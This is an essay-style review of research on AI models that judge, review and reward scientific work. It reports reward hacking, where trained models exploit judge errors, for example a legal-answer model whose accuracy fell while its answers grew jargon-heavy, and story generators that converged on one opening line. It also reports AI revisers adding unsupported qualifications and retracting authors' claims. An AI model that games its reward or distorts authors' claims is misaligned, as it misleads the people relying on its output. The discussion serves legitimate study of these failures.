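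Foster and colleagues also tested judges on 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier runs. Three leading models, working only from the text, picked the program that led to better results 65–67% of the time, and combining their opinions raised this to 69%. An agent that could spend five minutes on trial runs was right 79% of the time, and one with four hours was right 84% of the time. When a quick trial is possible, it evidently helps more than a second opinion. A judge trained on editorial records would be more useful for choices that no quick trial can inform, such as which question to study.

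Journals could use a similar filter on submissions, but its mistakes would mostly hurt authors. They know their paper well and have every reason to object, but a desk rejection seldom includes reasons they could dispute. An editor could limit the harm by letting the model sort only the papers on which it is most confident, since the models trained on journal tiers were far more accurate on their most confident predictions. The editor could also use it to decide which papers to read first instead of which to reject.

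### Advising authors and editors

Advice is the safest use, because someone who knows the work reads it before acting on it. In *AI for Auto-Research*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) survey AI systems for every stage of research and conclude that they are most reliable when people stay in charge. But this protects against bad advice only if the reader has the time and motive to reject it, and an author who wants to get published has a reason to accept any suggestion that raises a reviewer's score.

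A higher score after revision is also ambiguous. Kong and colleagues describe a system that raised a draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5 overnight through repeated AI review and revision. The system ran more than 20 experiments and removed unsupported claims, so the paper may well have improved. But changes in presentation alone can raise AI reviewers' scores.

In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 AI models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT and asked for revisions that would hold up under peer review. Each model saw one paragraph at a time, without the rest of the paper. They counted the added qualifications that nothing in the original paragraph supported, such as a statement that the results do not establish some conclusion.

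In paragraphs that analysed results, the authors had written 0.04 of these per 100 words. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 0.08, GPT-5.5 wrote 0.47 and GPT-6 Astra wrote 1.30. Across all the paragraphs, GPT-6 Astra also retracted 7.9% of the authors' claims, which the other models almost never did. When asked only to polish the text, every model stayed close to the authors' level. The effect was strongest when the request mentioned a reviewer's likely concerns, but asking for a scientifically accurate paragraph also produced most of it.

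Some of this caution was justified. Two PhD students compared GPT-6 Astra's treatment of 58 claims with the full papers. They agreed that it had changed 48 of the claims, and both considered 28 of the changes warranted and ten unnecessary. The added qualifications were less useful. The students checked 60 of them, from three models, and both called 36 redundant and 16 warranted.

AI reviewers rewarded the qualifications anyway. When Liao and colleagues deleted them and changed nothing else, the overall score fell by an average of 0.82 points out of ten, though some of the fall may reflect other content deleted with them. But four PhD students found GPT-6 Astra's revisions for reviewers harder to read than its polished versions (5.05 against 5.75 out of 7), and thought the authors sounded less certain. The students still answered every question about the content correctly, but four readers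 are too few to support a firm conclusion.

*Style over Substance?* found that hedges lowered AI reviewers' scores, which seems to contradict this. Perhaps a vague "may" weakens a claim, whereas a stated limitation answers an objection in advance. Or the AI reviewers in the two studies may have scored papers differently. Either way, an author who revises to raise the score could end up with a paper that suits one AI reviewer but not its human readers. Liao and colleagues recommend against using AI review scores to select or train revisions without checking the qualifications against the evidence.

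Editors face a different risk. If they see a model's score before forming their own opinion, the score may influence them. They can avoid this by writing down a verdict before looking at the score. The verdict also gives the journal a human label to train on later.

### Rewarding a model that proposes ideas

When a judge model supplies rewards, it scores thousands of outputs that no person reads, so people find its mistakes only if they examine the trained model afterwards. The model trained to propose studies using rewards from a citation-trained judge had few protections against undetected mistakes. Gu and colleagues added more protections in TIGER, which also uses one researcher's taste instead of citations.

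Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 ideas, five for each of 400 real research requests, from −2 for ideas they disliked to 2 for ideas they liked. Three AI models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) scored the same ideas against a list of criteria. The team then trained a separate 27-billion-parameter reward model on each rater's scores.

The main part of this training extends the Bradley–Terry formula from two items to five. It turns a person's ratings for one request into shares that add up to 1:

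share of an idea = e^(its rating / 0.5) / (sum of e^(rating / 0.5) over all five ideas)

If a researcher rates the five ideas 2, 1, 0, 0 and −1, the first idea gets an 85% share and the second gets 12%. The reward model learns to give scores that produce the same shares. A smaller part of the training keeps its scores close to the original ratings, so that they also mean something outside the group of five.

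The table shows how often the reward models put two ideas in the same order as each rater. The middle column covers reward models trained on other raters of the same kind (the other person, or the other two AI models), and the last column covers reward models trained on raters of the other kind.

| Rater to predict | Trained on this rater | Trained on the same kind of rater | Trained on the other kind |
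|---|---|---|---|
| PhD researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4–67.1% |
| PhD researcher 2 | 80.0% | 74.6% | 45.8–62.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.4% | 76.0–76.8% | 59.9–67.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.9% | 83.6–91.3% | 60.3–71.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 82.7–90.7% | 60.0–71.7% |

The two researchers' tastes were much closer to each other than to any AI model's. A laboratory that used a general AI model's ratings instead of its own researchers' would therefore get a rather different reward. Part of the gap may arise because only the reward models trained on AI ratings also read a literature review. The results in the first column also look slightly better than they should, because the team used the same 80 requests to choose which version of each reward model to keep.

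The team next trained a smaller model, with eight billion weights, to write ideas. It wrote eight for each request. A separate model rewrote each idea in plain, restrained language, and the reward model scored only this version, so that confident wording would not raise the score. An AI quality judge scored the original from 0 to 4 on faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence, and each point below 4 lowered the reward by 0.25.

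reward = taste score − quality penalties − format penalty − length penalty

An idea with a taste score of 1.2 that is four points short of full marks for quality gets a reward of 0.2. Another idea with a taste score of 0.9 that is one point short gets 0.65, so training favours the second idea. The general AI judge's quality penalties can total 5, which is more than the four-point range of a researcher's ratings, so they can easily outweigh the researcher's taste.

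Each PhD researcher then chose between ideas from their own version of TIGER and ideas from the older GPT-4.1, without knowing which was which. One preferred TIGER's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30. The overall rate of 60% is respectable for such a small model, but random choices would favour TIGER at least this often about 8% of the time. Neither researcher compared the trained model with the same model before training, so these results do not show how much the training helped.

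Gu and colleagues trained versions of the Terra system that each lacked one part, to find out what that part contributed. GPT-5.6 Terra, the rater whose taste the system had learned, compared the ideas from these versions with those from the full system.

| Part removed | Comparisons won by the full system |
|---|---|
| Quality judge | 69 of 76 |
| Taste reward | 51 of 76 |
| Neutral rewriting | 45 of 76 |

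The result for the quality judge could not be luck, though the result for rewriting could be. Without the quality penalties, the writing model could optimise for a high predicted score from Terra, and it produced ideas that Terra rarely preferred. The comparison has only one AI rater, whose criteria overlapped with the quality judge's, so the penalties might matter less for a human researcher with unusual taste.

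### Why an accurate judge can still give bad rewards

A judge's accuracy on human papers only covers the kinds of things people write, and a model in training soon writes other things. For example, human papers that report a trial with 10,000 patients tend to be good, because few careless teams can organise one. A judge could learn to give any mention of 10,000 patients a high score. People cannot easily exploit this, since they would have to run the trial, but a model that writes proposals can promise 10,000 patients every time without having to run a trial.

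Even rare mistakes by the judge can distort training. Suppose it greatly overrates 1% of the proposals a model writes. If the model writes eight proposals for each request, about 8% of these groups of eight will contain at least one overrated proposal, which will usually score highest. Training then makes such proposals more common. Once they make up 5% of all proposals, they appear in a third of the groups, and at 20% they appear in 83%. The judge could still be 99% accurate on human papers throughout.

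*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a more serious case. As a model trained on legal questions earned higher rewards, its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon, which probably made them look better to someone who could not check the law.

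The most relevant evidence for research judgement comes from creative writing, which also has no answer key. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a large judge on readers' votes for stories and used it as the standard. They then trained smaller judges to imitate it, and used the smaller judges to supply rewards for models that wrote stories. Some of the smaller judges reasoned in writing before choosing the better story, and the others answered directly.

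At every size, the judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of human stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the large judge rated the writing model higher when it had been trained with a judge that answered directly. In one run with a reasoning judge, the writing model's rating climbed to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual scale for such ratings, the model at its peak would beat the final version about 85% of the time. The final version was also rated slightly below a model whose judge had received no special training (542).

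These ratings come from an AI judge, not from readers, and a second AI judge found no clear difference between the two kinds of writing model. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. In one of the runs with a direct judge, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line, a finding that doesn't depend on any judge's ratings. A laboratory could similarly end up with research proposals that each look good alone but are nearly all the same. It could detect this by counting repeated ideas, but not by scoring proposals one at a time.

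One remedy is to retrain the judge on new human judgements of the model's latest outputs. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows the problem but helps less each time. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) show in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* that it can also do harm.

Suppose that a good proposal has to be both feasible and novel, and that one judge checks only feasibility. A common measure of a judge is how often it scores a random success above a random failure, counting ties as half. Let q be the share of failed proposals that are feasible but not novel. A perfect judge of feasibility gives these the same score as the successes, so its result is

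1 − q/2

At first many proposals are infeasible. If q is 0.16, the perfect judge scores 0.92. Training then teaches the writing model to make nearly every proposal feasible, so q rises to 0.96 and the same judge scores 0.52, which looks like guessing. Cieślak and Łubiński found almost exactly this fall in an experiment on school mathematics problems, where the perfect judge checked the format of the answers.

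A developer who saw the 0.52 might retrain the judge on recent proposals. Hardly any of those are infeasible, so the judge could lose its ability to recognise infeasible ones. The solution is to keep old failures in the training data and test each judge on the kind of failure it is meant to catch. For editorial records, this means keeping plenty of rejected papers with broken proofs and bad statistics, even if AI agents now rarely submit such papers.

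### When the model's choices become the next record

A judge model's standards stay fixed while a field's standards change. The management models trained on papers from 2015–2020 already rated too many recent pitches as exceptional. A fixed model would also keep favouring the topics and methods that were popular when its training data ended. Retraining on recent records solves this only if the recent decisions are independent of the model. AI already writes some conference reviews, and if a judge model also filters submissions, the next model will be trained partly on its choices.

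A small preference can grow in this way. Suppose two topics produce equally good papers and start with the same number of submissions, but the judge accepts 27% of papers on the first topic and 23% on the second. If researchers divide each round's submissions in the same proportion as the previous round's acceptances, the first topic will account for 54% of submissions after one round, 69% after five and 83% after ten. Real researchers don't follow acceptances so closely, which would slow the drift. But a judge retrained on each round's acceptances might come to favour the first topic more strongly, which would speed it up.

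There is some evidence that AI is already associated with narrower research. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and identified 310,957 that used AI methods. The researchers converted each title and abstract into a point in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together, then measured how far samples of papers spread out. The papers that used AI were 4.63% less spread out than the others. Papers citing the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people worked on the same popular problems without building on each other's results.

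The main driver seemed to be the availability of data, since AI research clustered in areas that already had a lot of it. The study covers scientists who use AI in their work, mostly with methods older than language models, rather than AI that judges research. Hao and colleagues also say they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Another paper, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), calls the overall evidence on AI and scientific creativity mixed.

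Papers that used AI received nearly twice as many citations per year as other papers, and were more common in high-impact journals. A judge model trained on citations or journal tiers would therefore tend to favour papers that used AI. If a laboratory then used that model to choose projects, the model would push it towards topics that were already crowded.

The best counterargument is that human gatekeepers have the same faults. University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, a project page from the same research group, points out that local incentives already push scientists to optimise what they know. In 2008, James Evans, who later co-wrote the study of 41.3 million papers, linked electronic publication to a narrowing of science. Grant reviewers marked down unusual proposals, and economics referees seem to have held women to a higher standard. People can also be misled more easily than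 a model. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* (2025), human experts often chose a mathematically complex idea that turned out not to work, while a trained model did not.

A model's faults are also easier to measure. In a day, a developer can show it thousands of pairs of papers that differ only in topic or authors' names, and then correct whatever bias appears. No journal could do that with its editors. The counterargument may well be right, then, about average quality of judgement, and a carefully tested model could be fairer than the people it assists.

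The argument is weaker when many journals use the same model. Suppose an unusual but good paper has a 30% chance of acceptance at each of five journals. If the editors decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). If all five rely on the same model and it gives the same answer every time, the chance stays at 30%. The ward-lighting paper was accepted by its third journal because that journal judged it differently. Laboratories that share a judge model would have the same problem when choosing experiments.

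Journals and laboratories can keep some of that independence by using judges trained on different records. They could also mark every decision that a model influenced, so that later developers can leave those decisions out or give them less weight. A conference could reserve a twentieth of its places for a lottery among papers that reviewers consider correct but the model scores low. If those papers later proved as useful as the rest, the organisers would know that the model was missing something, and the next training set would include examples of it.
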